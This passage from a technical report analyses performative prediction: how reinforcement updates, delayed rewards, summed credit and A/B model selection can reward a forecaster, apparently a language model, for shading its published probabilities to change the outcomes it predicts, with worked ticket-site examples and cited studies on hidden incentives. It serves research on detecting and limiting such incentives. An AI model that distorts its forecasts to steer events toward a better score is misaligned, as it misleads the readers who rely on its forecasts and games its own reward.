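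Training also tends to end exploration early. If the model controls the spread of its forecasts, updates favor a narrower spread because narrow draws score better. With a slope of 0.01, this pressure reaches two standard errors after about 16,000 concerts, while the signal from influence needs 3 million, and more as the spread shrinks. At a slope of 0.2, the signal from influence appears first.

The limit fails in two cases. The first is a slope above one half, where the influence term grows faster than the accuracy term as the forecast moves, and the forecast runs to 0 or 1. The second is a reward that doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the site rewarded its forecasts whenever a concert sold out, as a video platform might reward predictions that led to more viewing. The signal-to-noise ratio would still be b · s / √(f(1 − f)), so the influence would take just as long to detect. But with no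 accuracy term to pull it back, the forecast would climb to 1, and with a slope of 0.2, sell-outs would rise to 40%. A weak slope therefore protects a system scored on accuracy much better than one rewarded for the outcome.

### Many outcomes, or many forecasts of one outcome

A site that forecasts 1,000 concerts gets 1,000 outcomes, and each one adds to the signal even if the outcomes are not independent. Fine weather may help two concerts sell out on the same night, but the site's random draws for them are unrelated, so the weather doesn't push the mean consistently in either direction and both concerts add fully to the signal.

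Now suppose the site forecasts the same concert repeatedly, posting a new draw every day for 30 days. Fans respond to the average of the draws they have seen, again with a slope of 0.2, and the site scores all 30 forecasts against the one result. As when the site published the average of ten draws, each draw gets credit only for its own share of the effect, here a thirtieth, so the mean settles at 0.248 instead of 0.167.

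The site would also need more concerts to detect the signal, 225,000 instead of 7,500, because the average of 30 draws varies much less than one draw does. In general, if M separately sampled and separately scored forecasts move one event together, each captures about 1/M of their joint effect, and detecting the signal takes M times as many events.

A change to the whole model keeps the full effect. If engineers replaced the model with one that lowered all 30 forecasts by eight points, the average that fans saw would also fall by eight points, and the expected score would improve by the full 0.0042. A comparison between whole models, such as an A/B test, could find this improvement. Similarly, if the site pooled the reward by giving every forecast the average score of all 30, the expected update would again contain the whole influence term.

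In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by any action open to it, such as deploying a different predictor. In their model, several firms serve one population, each person picks a firm at random, and each firm chooses the predictor that scores best once its own effect on the data is counted. With more firms, each has less power, and the market approaches a performatively stable point, where every firm predicts as if it had no influence. If the firms collude, their power adds up and they choose the performatively optimal point, as a monopoly would.

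Forecasters of the same event resemble these firms. If a hundred sites each trained their own model to forecast the same concert, training would hardly distort their forecasts. Sites that licensed one model could act like a monopoly, but only if the developer scored their forecasts together or chose between models on their combined results.

Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a firm can gain from steering, compared with ordinary supervised learning on past data. The limit is four times the firm's performative power, multiplied by the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. The ticket site has the most influence when it forecasts a sell-out with certainty, which raises the chance of one from 25% to 40%, so its performative power is 0.15. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the Brier score by at most 1, so the limit is 0.6. The actual gain is 0.0042.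 The limit is much higher because it also has to cover responses with sudden jumps, and smooth, weak influence produces much smaller gains.

### Influence that researchers have measured

Few people have measured how an event responds to a published probability, so there are few actual values of the influence slope. But researchers have measured related effects, in which a platform's predictions decide what people see.

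Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results. Each time one of the 85 participants searched, the extension chose an arrangement at random and applied it before the participant saw the page. It reordered or hid items but never added any. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension left the page alone, 43% of clicks went to the top result. When it swapped the top two results, that same link, now second, got 24%. Moving the top link down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

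Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a rearranged page doesn't affect how the person behaves on later searches. To make this plausible, they kept the changes small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. They contrast this with a Bing experiment in the European Commission's case against Google, which had to stop after a week because the changes made the search results noticeably worse. A small group of recruited volunteers may not represent all users, although the Commission's figures for Britain showed a similar effect for a two-place drop.

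A small change in a prediction can move an item a whole position in a ranking, so the outcome can jump. Suppose a search engine drew its predicted click rate for a link at random with a spread of 0.05, and the next link's prediction lay exactly at the mean. The link would rank first in half the draws and second in the other half. If the 19-point gap applied, the influence slope averaged over the draws would be about 1.5, far above the one-half limit. Training could easily pick this up, since roughly 150 searches would give a two-standard-error signal.

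Advertising effects are much smaller. Hardt and colleagues cite a study of search advertisements by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase on a click rate of about 2.3%.

The effect of an advertisement on what people buy is even harder to detect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online advertisements to randomly chosen people. In a typical retail campaign, the average person spent $7 with the retailer during the study period, with a standard deviation of $75. A campaign that earned a healthy 25% return would raise spending by 35 cents per person, or 0.0047 standard deviations, and would explain about five millionths of the variation in sales. In an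 experiment with two million people, half of whom saw the advertisements, the expected effect would be 3.3 standard errors from zero. With 200,000 people, it would be about one standard error from zero.

Their formula has the same form as the one for the ticket site. If the site published 0.20 for half its concerts and 0.30 for the other half, an influence slope of 0.02 would be about as hard to detect as the effect of that campaign. The last column below gives the number of observations each group needs for the difference between them to equal two standard errors.

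| Comparison | Effect | Observations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Top Google result, first or second place | 43% or 24% of clicks | 50 searches |
| Ticket site, forecast 0.20 or 0.30, slope 0.2 | 24% or 26% sell out | 3,750 concerts |
| Search advertisement, second or first slot | 2.3% or 2.8% clicked | 8,700 showings |
| Display campaign, not shown or shown | $7.00 or $7.35 spent | 370,000 people |
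| Ticket site, forecast 0.20 or 0.30, slope 0.01 | 24.95% or 25.05% sell out | 1.5 million concerts |

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the advertising study, reports that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. The working paper adds that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if firms can rarely tell from their results whether they are spending too much or too little. Similarly, if influence on a forecaster is weak, luck should leave different training runs with different small errors, and the influence would show only in the average of those errors.

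### Measuring a forecaster's own influence

A developer can't measure the slope from an ordinary log of forecasts and results, because a good forecaster gives higher numbers to concerts that are more likely to sell out anyway. If its forecasts are accurate, 10% of the concerts with a forecast of 0.1 sell out, as do 60% of those with a forecast of 0.6. A line through these results has a slope of 1, whether the forecasts influence fans strongly or not at all.

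Lewis and Rao found the same problem in advertising, where marketers choose whom to reach. In one of their examples, the targeted people were only 10% more likely to buy even without the advertisement, and this produced a difference 600 times as large as its effect.

Random variation solves this, and a forecaster that samples its answers already provides some. Comparing outcomes across forecasts that differ only by chance is a randomised experiment. The developer can also vary the forecasts on purpose, as Hamaguchi and colleagues do by deploying slightly shifted models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such shifts, for instance slightly different prices in different local markets, to build confidence intervals for a model that changes its own data.

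Shifting the published forecasts further reduces the number of concerts needed to detect their effect. With a slope of 0.2, publishing 0.24 for some concerts and 0.26 for others would take about 190,000 concerts to give a two-standard-error result. Publishing 0.15 and 0.35 would take fewer than 2,000, but readers would get forecasts that were all wrong by eight percentage points.

An experiment that is too small can also mislead when it does find an effect, because its estimate is then too large, as Lewis and Rao note. If the true slope were 0.01 and the site tested it on 7,500 concerts with a spread of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.1. Any estimate that passed the two-standard-error threshold would be at least 0.2 in size, or twenty times the true slope.

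Hardt's estimate from three successive models doesn't require publishing deliberately shifted forecasts, because it uses changes that retraining makes anyway. As the ticket site's forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.30 to 0.26, about 1,000 concerts in each of the two seasons would put the estimate two standard errors from zero. With a slope of 0.01, reaching that threshold would take about 245,000 concerts a season.

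A problem far smaller than noise can ruin the method. If concerts simply became more popular, raising the chance of a sell-out by one percentage point in the second season, the estimated slope would fall from 0.2 to 0.15. With a true slope of 0.01, the estimate would be −0.03, and the developer would conclude that the forecasts were self-defeating. Comparing different forecasts at the same time avoids this problem, because both groups of concerts share the change in popularity.

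Even a developer who has the right slope may be too confident about where retraining will end. If luck raises this season's results, the next forecast will be too high and will raise next season's results. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), extending the work of Li and colleagues, show that intervals that ignore this inherited error can miss the stable point far more often than they should. This happened in simulations, in data based on a school programme, and in a system that learns how to route requests between language models. For the ticket site, Li and colleagues' variance formula makes the long-run interval only 2% wider at a slope of 0.2, but 2.3 times as wide at a slope of 0.9.

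The easiest improvement is to measure something less noisy than the final result. In *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, Chen, Chen and Li (2024) argue that reducing each deployment to a single summary wastes data, because every person's response to a deployed model contains information about its influence. The ticket site could randomise the forecast for each visitor and record who buys. Suppose visitors have a 10% chance of buying if they see 0.20 and a 10.5% chance if they see 0.30. Detecting this difference would take about 29,000 visitors per forecast. At 1,000 visitors per concert, that is about 60 concerts for both forecasts, instead of 7,500. The site would still have to work out how purchases translate into sell-outs, and the comparison would fail if visitors told one another which forecast they had seen.

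## What does a long wait for the outcome do to the credit?

Visitors who see a forecast may buy within minutes, but the forecast can't be scored until the concert, which can be months away. Suppose the ticket site publishes each forecast 90 days before the show and updates its model every day. By the night of the show, the model that made the forecast is 90 updates out of date.

The site still draws one forecast per concert from a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the outcome response is again 0.2 + 0.2p. Numbers without a named source are this report's calculations from these assumptions.

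### One forecast and its record

On day 0 the model samples a forecast of 0.20 for a concert, and the site publishes it. To learn from the result, the site has to store the prompt, everything else the model read before answering, and the forecast with any text around it. It should also store the model version and the probability the model had of sampling that answer. If that probability is missing from the log, engineers can recompute it from a saved copy of that version.

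Some fans see the low number and put off buying. On day 90 there are seats left, so the forecast gets a reward of −0.04, which is better than average. The site finds the stored record and makes a forecast of 0.20 more likely. It applies this update to the current model, since the day-0 model no longer makes forecasts.

Waiting doesn't by itself remove the influence term. The update multiplies the reward by the derivative of the stored forecast's log-probability, and the 90-day wait isn't a factor in that product. If the site froze its model while it waited, the average push on the mean would be −0.1, the same as if the result had come in overnight.

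Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied learners whose feedback arrives late, with a time stamp that shows which prediction it concerns. They measured how delay affects *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When outcomes vary at random, delay adds regret that depends on how many predictions are awaiting feedback at once. For a site that forecasts one concert a day, that number is about 90.

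When outcomes can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running a separate copy of the learner for each prediction still awaiting its outcome. With 91 copies, each learns from only one forecast in 91. If the learner's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of predictions, the regret guarantee becomes about 9.5 times weaker.

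The ticket site fits the random case. Each concert has its own luck, which the forecast doesn't change, but the forecast determines how much luck the concert needs to sell out. The best fixed forecast is then one-sixth, so a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero will approach the distorted forecast despite the delay.

Delay does limit how fast the site can learn. In the earlier example with immediate results, each update closed 12% of the distance to one-sixth. At that rate, with results 90 days old, the site would keep cutting its forecast for three months after it was low enough, then keep raising it for too long, and the swings would grow. The forecast settles only if each daily update closes less than about 1.7% of the distance.

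If the site loses the link between forecasts and results, the influence term disappears, because the site can then train only on newly drawn forecasts, as it did with its archive. If it loses the link for one concert in three and uses new draws for those, the influence term shrinks by a third and the mean settles at 0.20.

### The model has moved on

Suppose the mean forecast drifted from 0.25 to 0.20 in those 90 days. The stored forecasts came from the old bell curve, but the site needs to know which way to move the new one. *Importance weights* correct for this. The site multiplies each stored forecast's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. A stored 0.20 gets a weight of 1.65 because the current model is more likely to produce it, and a stored 0.30 gets 0.22.

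On average, the weighted update equals the update the site would get from fresh forecasts, influence term included. The cost is information, because a few forecasts with large weights dominate the average. Statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of fresh forecasts that would give equally precise results. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the share that remains is

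e^(−d²/σ²).

A shift of one standard deviation, from 0.25 to 0.20, leaves about 37% of the sample, and a shift of two leaves about 2%. Moving from the fixed point to one-sixth, which the influence term rewards, would leave only 6%. Influence was already hard to detect in fresh outcomes, and these losses multiply the number of concerts the site needs to detect it.

Long answers make the problem worse, because the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. Suppose the model has changed only slightly, so that each token's squared weight averages 1.01 instead of 1. The effective sample size is then about 14% of the actual one for 200-token answers, and almost zero for 1,000-token answers. A forecaster that reasons at length before giving a number could therefore get little use from its 90-day-old answers, even if its forecasts had barely changed.

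If engineers skip the correction, the effect depends on the baseline. The table gives the average push on the mean when the current mean is 0.20 and the stored forecasts came from a mean of 0.25.

| Treatment of the old forecasts | Average push |
|---|---|
| Importance weights | −0.04 |
| No weights, baseline from the old forecasts' own average reward | −0.10 |
| No weights, baseline from the current model's average reward | −0.17 |
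| No weights and no baseline | −3.9 |

With a baseline from the same period as the forecasts, the site applies the update that was right 90 days ago. A baseline from today makes the old forecasts look worse than average, so the update also pushes the model away from its old predictions. With no baseline, the update is nearly a hundred times too strong. Every Brier reward is negative, so the update makes all the old forecasts less likely, and any drift causes more drift. These errors would occur even if fans didn't react to anything. If the model stops moving, the old and new bell curves coincide and the four rows agree again.

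The delay hardly matters in FutureWorld, which rewards stored forecasts a day later. On that schedule, each forecast should come from a model only one update older than the one that receives the reward. Han and colleagues' records contain the question, the searches, the forecast and the result, but not the sampling probability or model version. With a 90-day horizon, their system would need at least one of those missing items to compute weights.

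Weights correct for changes in the model but not in the audience. If fans stop paying attention to the listings, results from earlier forecasts that they did react to will keep arriving for another 90 days, and the update will keep crediting low forecasts for an effect they no longer have.

### Ninety days of other causes

A late result can reflect other things that happened while the site waited. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of measuring how much an action contributed to a later reward. Most of the common measures capture the correlation between actions and rewards, which is easier to learn than the causal effect but less reliable when circumstances change. For the ticket site, the correlation equals the causal effect because the site draws its forecasts at random.

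One of the measures, the *counterfactual advantage*, separates an action's contribution from luck by adjusting the reward for later events that the action didn't influence. Suppose one artist in four has a hit during the 90 days, and 70% of their concerts sell out, compared with 10% of the other artists' concerts. If the site compares each forecast only with forecasts for artists who also had a hit, or also didn't, the variance of the adjusted rewards is 36% lower, so the site can detect its influence with about 4,800 concerts instead of 7,500. The adjustment doesn't change the size of the influence term.

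The condition that the action didn't influence those later events is important. First-week ticket sales would violate it, because the forecast changes them. If the forecast affects the concert only through those sales, a baseline that adjusts for them cancels the influence term completely, and the mean returns to 0.25. A developer who wanted to remove the credit could do this on purpose, provided the log captures every way readers react.

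### Quick questions return first

Only resolved questions produce rewards, so a new system learns first from questions that resolve quickly. Suppose the site starts today and makes equal numbers of forecasts each day for events 1, 30 and 90 days away. After 60 days, it has 59 days' worth of results for the 1-day questions, 30 for the 30-day questions and none for the 90-day questions. The 90-day questions have supplied about 6% of all results after 100 days and 28% after a year.

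Training therefore rewards influence on tomorrow's events long before the site has any evidence about events three months away. A large model may carry the habit of exaggerating over to longer-term questions, because the same parameters produce both forecasts. If exaggeration doesn't improve the score on those questions, training starts to correct the habit only when the first of them resolve. Short-term questions also leave people less time to react, so the model will probably learn its first habits from events that readers can change within a day or two.

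How soon a result arrives can also depend on what the result is. The site learns that a concert has sold out when the last ticket goes, perhaps weeks ahead, but it learns that a concert hasn't sold out only on the night. Suppose 25% of concerts sell out, and half of those do so at least 45 days before the show. If the site starts training on day 45, when the first batch of concerts is halfway through its wait, every result it has is a sell-out. If it instead counts the concerts still on sale as failures, the share of sell-outs in its data is only 12.5%.

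Once results arrive at a steady rate, the early and late ones balance. But if the number of concerts on the site keeps doubling every 90 days, sell-outs stay at about 29% of each day's results, because their results arrive early and so come from newer, larger batches.

Advertisers have the same problem with purchases. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) describes *conversions*, such as a purchase on the advertiser's website, that come up to a month after the advertisement. The paper adds a second model that predicts the delay. A missing conversion counts as a "no" if more time has passed than that model expects, and the example stays out of the training set if it is too early to tell. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses importance weights to correct for purchases that have not yet come in.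 The ticket site's weights adjust for a changed model instead of late labels, so a forecaster with long horizons could need both kinds.

These corrections assume that the predictor doesn't affect the delay. The main guarantee Joulani and colleagues prove for worst-case outcomes also requires this. At the ticket site, a high forecast hurries fans and a low one slows them, so the forecast affects both the result and when it arrives.

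That matters most when there is a cutoff. According to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), advertisers choose how long after a click a purchase still counts, from two hours to 90 days. If the ticket site recorded every concert still on sale after 45 days as a failure, a low forecast would earn the same credit for delaying a sell-out past the cutoff as for preventing one, even though a delayed sell-out would still fill the hall on the night.

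### Several forecasts of one concert

The site could forecast the same concert 90 days ahead and again later. It could reward each forecast with either its own score or that score plus all later ones. Reinforcement learning normally uses the sum, because the value of an early move in a game can lie entirely in what it makes possible later.

Suppose only the first forecast comes early enough to sway fans, and the later ones give the true chance of a sell-out. The first forecast still affects the later forecasts' scores, because the outcome is easier to predict when a sell-out is less likely.

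| Reward for the first forecast | Where it settles | Chance of a sell-out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.167 | 23.3% |
| Its own score plus one later score | 0.071 | 21.4% |
| Its own score plus two or more later scores | 0 | 20% |

With two later forecasts, the first one is no longer accurate at all. It puts the chance of a sell-out at zero, yet one concert in five still sells out. The later forecasts gain more than the first one loses. Dai's argument that training works against such a sacrifice holds only when each forecast gets just its own score, because a summed score rewards the sacrifice.

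The effect shrinks if the later forecasts are nearly certain. A forecast made when three seats are left scores close to zero whatever the first forecast was, so its score has little room to improve. The group-relative baseline would also cancel the effect if the site drew four series of forecasts, published one and scored all four against the same concert.

AlphaBet comes close to the summed version. The stated objective is the total score over all the dates on which the model forecasts an event, but the update gives each date's output only that date's reward. In one variant, the model keeps a notebook from date to date, so an early note can help a later forecast but gets no credit for it. Ye and colleagues call this update a per-date surrogate for the full gradient and leave credit across dates to future work.

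Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events, with about four forecast dates each, that had already resolved, so forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes. Adding credit across dates in this environment would reward useful notes and better searches, which is the reason to add it. If the same code ran on open questions with published forecasts, it would also reward an early forecast for making the event easier to predict.

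### When the public reacts slowly

So far, each forecast has had its full effect on its own concert, but people often react more slowly. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a bank changes its rules. The data then depend on earlier models as well as the current one, a setting researchers call *stateful*.

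*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends performative prediction to cases where the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. In one of its examples, some groups react to the current model while others are still reacting to older ones. In another, each round's data mix last round's data with the full response to the current model, so the effect of each old model fades geometrically.

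The ticket site follows the second pattern if it forecasts one concert of a certain kind each week and the chance of a sell-out moves only a tenth of the way each week towards 0.2 + 0.2p. Each forecast then affects its own concert's chance of selling out with a slope of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The rest of its effect falls on later concerts, whose scores go to other forecasts. If each forecast is credited only with its own concert's score, the mean forecast settles at 0.244, which is almost accurate.

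Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the stateful setting fits the standard reinforcement learning template, with the current data as the state and the deployed model as the action. If the site credits each forecast with the undiscounted sum of all later concerts' scores, the small effects add up to the full slope of 0.2. The distortion then returns, and the mean settles at one-sixth again.

Slow reactions also complicate supervised retraining, though they don't add an influence term to it. If the site refits its forecast every week, each refit closes only 8% of the distance to 0.25, compared with 80% when fans react at once. Hardt's method, which estimates the feedback from successive models, would then be badly wrong. The ratio of successive changes would be 0.92, and a developer would mistake a weak influence for a very strong one.

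Memory can even stop retraining from settling. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the prediction. With ε at 0.6 and no memory, retraining would settle at 2.5. With memory, each change in the prediction is 1.2 times the one before, so the predictions grow without limit. Waiting for the outcome to settle before each refit doesn't help, because a change of 1 in the prediction eventually moves the outcome by 1.5. Brown and colleagues prove that refitting every round converges if the data respond weakly enough, and that waiting between refits is then unnecessary. When groups react at different speeds, waiting takes about as many deployments but fewer rounds of training.

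*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption that a model's effects fade and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models, as might happen in a recommender system.

All of this work on retraining is meant to find stable models, but Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) look for the score-optimal one in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*. Their method keeps a decision fixed for a period called an epoch, until the public has nearly finished reacting, and then updates it. At the ticket site, a forecast would have to stay the same for about 22 weeks to have 90% of its effect.

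One version of the method needs only the observed loss. It shifts the decision slightly in a random direction, waits for the epoch to end, and updates the decision based on the resulting loss. The site could publish 0.30 for one epoch and 0.20 for another, then use the scores to move towards one-sixth, without a model of its fans. Ray and colleagues prove that this method converges under conditions that make the expected loss bowl-shaped. But their bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would make the method impractical for a large neural network.

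They tested it on data from San Francisco's SFpark trial, in which the city varied the price of street parking to keep a target share of spaces occupied. Drivers take time to notice a new price and change their habits. In simulations built on those data, prices that accounted for this delay brought occupancy closer to the target and were lower overall. The city wanted to influence drivers, so it had good reason to wait for the full effect. If developers compare forecasting models only after each has been live for months, a model would also get credit for its delayed influence, whether or not the developers intended that.

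## Can A/B tests and model selection reward influence without any gradient?

*Selection on deployment metrics* means keeping or dropping whole models according to their live scores. Comparing two models' average scores is enough to credit a model for its forecasts' effects, without a gradient or a record of which forecast came before which outcome.

Numbers without a named source in this section are this report's own calculations from the ticket site's assumed responses.

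### Search by comparison

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (2025) describes the standard A/B test between models. Engineers run a newly trained model and the deployed one on new production data, and the new model must score higher by more than chance would explain. Engineers then deploy the winner and build the next variants from it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar cycle for job-search alerts, in which the winning variant becomes the version that most members see. In two rounds, a measure of ranking quality rose by about 8% each time, and the number of daily users rose by a little over 0.1%.

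Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe companies' deployment choices as "human-driven RL" in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The process closely resembles reinforcement learning. People try out whole models instead of single forecasts, use the live metric as the reward, and keep the models that score higher. The paper also warns that when predictions change people, doing well can mean making people predictable.

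The ticket site shows how this brings influence back. Suppose it trains two models by supervised retraining, one plain and one with Hardt's penalty on large predictions, set at 0.4. The plain model settles at 0.25. The penalised model settles where m = (0.2 + 0.2m)/1.4, so m is exactly one-sixth, the score-optimal forecast.

| How the engineers compare the models | Plain model's score | Penalised model's score | Winner |
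|---|---|---|---|
| On last season's records, when the site published 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1926 | Plain |
| Live, each model on its own concerts | 0.1875 | 0.1833 | Penalised |

On old records the penalty only makes the forecasts worse, but in live use the forecasts' effect on buyers more than makes up for that. No update to either model contained an influence term, but the engineers introduced one by choosing the penalty based on its live score.

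Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about *hyperparameter search*, which tries out settings such as the size of a penalty. If the search scores each setting by the total loss while the model is running, it will favour settings that exploit the forecast's effect on the outcome, even if every update inside the run has a stop-gradient.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Experiments on this question date from 2020, when Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built two very simple tests in which a learner could score better by changing its own future data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they call an incentive *hidden* when some behaviour would improve a learner's score but the learner acts as if it wouldn't.

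In the first, a learner with no inputs guesses two random numbers each round and is scored on squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number in the next round is exactly zero instead of random. A second guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error, so it lowers the total error if the first number's variance is larger than that. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The gradient pulls the second guess towards zero and doesn't account for its effect on the first guess's error a round later.

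The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's, so steady cooperation earns 0 a round and steady defection earns −0.5. The learner used REINFORCE and counted only the current round's reward, so it should learn to defect. The designers want defection in this test because it means the learner isn't giving up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions.

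The plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The scoring and the rule for updating each learner stayed the same. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, giving up accuracy in the first and cooperating in the second.

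Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They plot the failure rates but give few exact figures.

They suggest two mechanisms. One is that the outer process optimises over a longer horizon than the inner one. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the reward summed over one or more rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one round.

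But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single round, so looking ahead can't be the only cause. The second mechanism is correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, which raises its current reward, so a process that copies high scorers will copy it. In the paper's example, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. That learner earns 0.5 for one round and gets copied, but in the next round its earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5. Q-learning has no outer process, but the same correlation can lead it to cooperate. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the experimenters had given it a particular starting state and one invented memory.

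Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy each round. If a learner sacrifices something now, the benefit goes to the competitor that takes its place. Swapping brought both tests back to nearly the plain result. The main exception was a population of ten with one-round intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed every time with swapping.

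They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network was trained with supervised learning to predict which article each user would click. Showing an article always raised that user type's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. In one condition, every ten steps, the least accurate of 20 recommenders were replaced with copies of the most accurate ones. Selection acted only on the trained models and did not change their settings.

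Over 20 matched trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Some of that drift happens in this simulation whatever the recommender does, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy matters more. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection caused less drift than those without it, and above 60% they caused more. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies diverge and the best behaviour comes to differ between them.

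Swapping wouldn't help the ticket site either. It separates a learner from the later effects of its outputs, but a ticket forecast affects the same concert it is scored on.

The experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive that the inner training hides. They use toy problems designed to have a large reward for influence, and no later paper discussed in this report repeats them.

### How many outcomes a live comparison needs

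A live forecaster usually has much less to gain from influence. To find a gap between two models' average scores, an A/B test needs about

N = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / gap²

outcomes in each arm, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two models' scores on single events. The figure 7.85 corresponds to a 5% test with 80% power. Such a test declares a difference between two equally good models one time in 20, and finds a real gap of the stated size four times in five.

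| What differs between the two models | Gap in expected Brier score | Outcomes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point or score-optimal forecast, slope 0.01 | 0.0000064 | 18 billion |
| Fixed point or score-optimal forecast, slope 0.05 | 0.00017 | 26 million |
| Fixed point or score-optimal forecast, slope 0.2 | 0.0042 | 57,000 |
| A forecast of 0.25 with or without "seats are usually available on the night" | 0.02 | 1,700 |
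| Two models at fixed points 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.16 | about 20 |

At FutureWorld's pace of 320 scored questions a day, the third comparison would take a year and the first more than 300,000 years.

The numbers rise this fast because the gain from shading a forecast is proportional to the square of the influence slope, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. If the slope is ten times smaller, an A/B test therefore needs about ten thousand times as many outcomes, while a score-function update needs only a hundred times as many. Even at a slope of 0.2, where the update needs 7,500 outcomes to reach two standard errors, an A/B test needs about 58,000 across its two arms to meet that looser standard.

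Engineers might skip the significance test and keep whichever model scored better. With 1,000 concerts per arm and a slope of 0.2, they would pick the score-optimal model about 64% of the time, which is a meaningful bias if they repeat the choice for years. With a slope of 0.01, they would pick it about half the time.

Luck also produces differences between models. If the site ran 20 identical copies of the 0.25 model on 1,000 concerts each, the best copy would typically beat the average by about 0.013, three times the possible gain from influence. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) studies what happens when a company credits product teams with the raw gains measured in their tests. Its model predicts that teams will then run too many imprecise tests. In its data from an Amazon product, launches fell by more than half and the value of testing rose by about 60% after a 2024 switch to estimates that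 discount noisy results. For a forecaster, the same discounting would also remove most of the selection for small influence gains.

Even when selection finds a shaded forecast, supervised retraining tends to pull the forecast back to the fixed point. Shading lasts only if it comes from something retraining doesn't change, such as the penalty.

The reassuring sentence is a trait of that kind. Engineers might put it in a template and test that template live. Retraining then adjusts the prediction to match the emptier halls. The fixed point moves from 0.25 to 0.2, and the template's advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.0275. Here selection and supervised retraining work together, though neither calculates the sentence's effect on buyers.

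### Choosing between fixed points

The last row of the table is the worrying case. In the earlier example with three fixed points, a retrained model ends up at 0.1 or 0.5, depending on where it starts. Models at both points are perfectly calibrated, so an accuracy check would not reveal a problem with either.

An A/B test needs only about 20 concerts per arm to find a statistically significant difference between the two models. The 0.5 model scores 0.25 on every concert. The 0.1 model scores 0.01 when seats remain, which happens nine times in ten, so it wins 90% of single-concert comparisons. If the site then gives the 0.1 model every concert, the sell-out rate for the half that the 0.5 model had handled falls from 50% to 10%, and the average score improves.

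Selection favors models that make outcomes predictable, whether the outcomes are good or bad. For the newspaper whose forecast affects a bank run, a model that publishes 0.6 and a model that publishes 0.9 are both accurate. The second has a better expected Brier score by 0.15, and an A/B test with roughly 25 outcomes per arm would be enough to select it, making bank runs more common. A model that publishes 0.1 has the same expected Brier score as one that publishes 0.9, so the choice between them depends on chance or on another metric the newspaper tracks, such as the number of readers.

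Supervised retraining doesn't compare fixed points, and Treutlein and Hudson count that as an advantage. A single live comparison gives it up.

If the influence slope, meaning how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast, stays below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point and selection can only shade the forecast. The slope probably stays below 1 for most published probabilities, though bank runs and search rankings are plausible exceptions.

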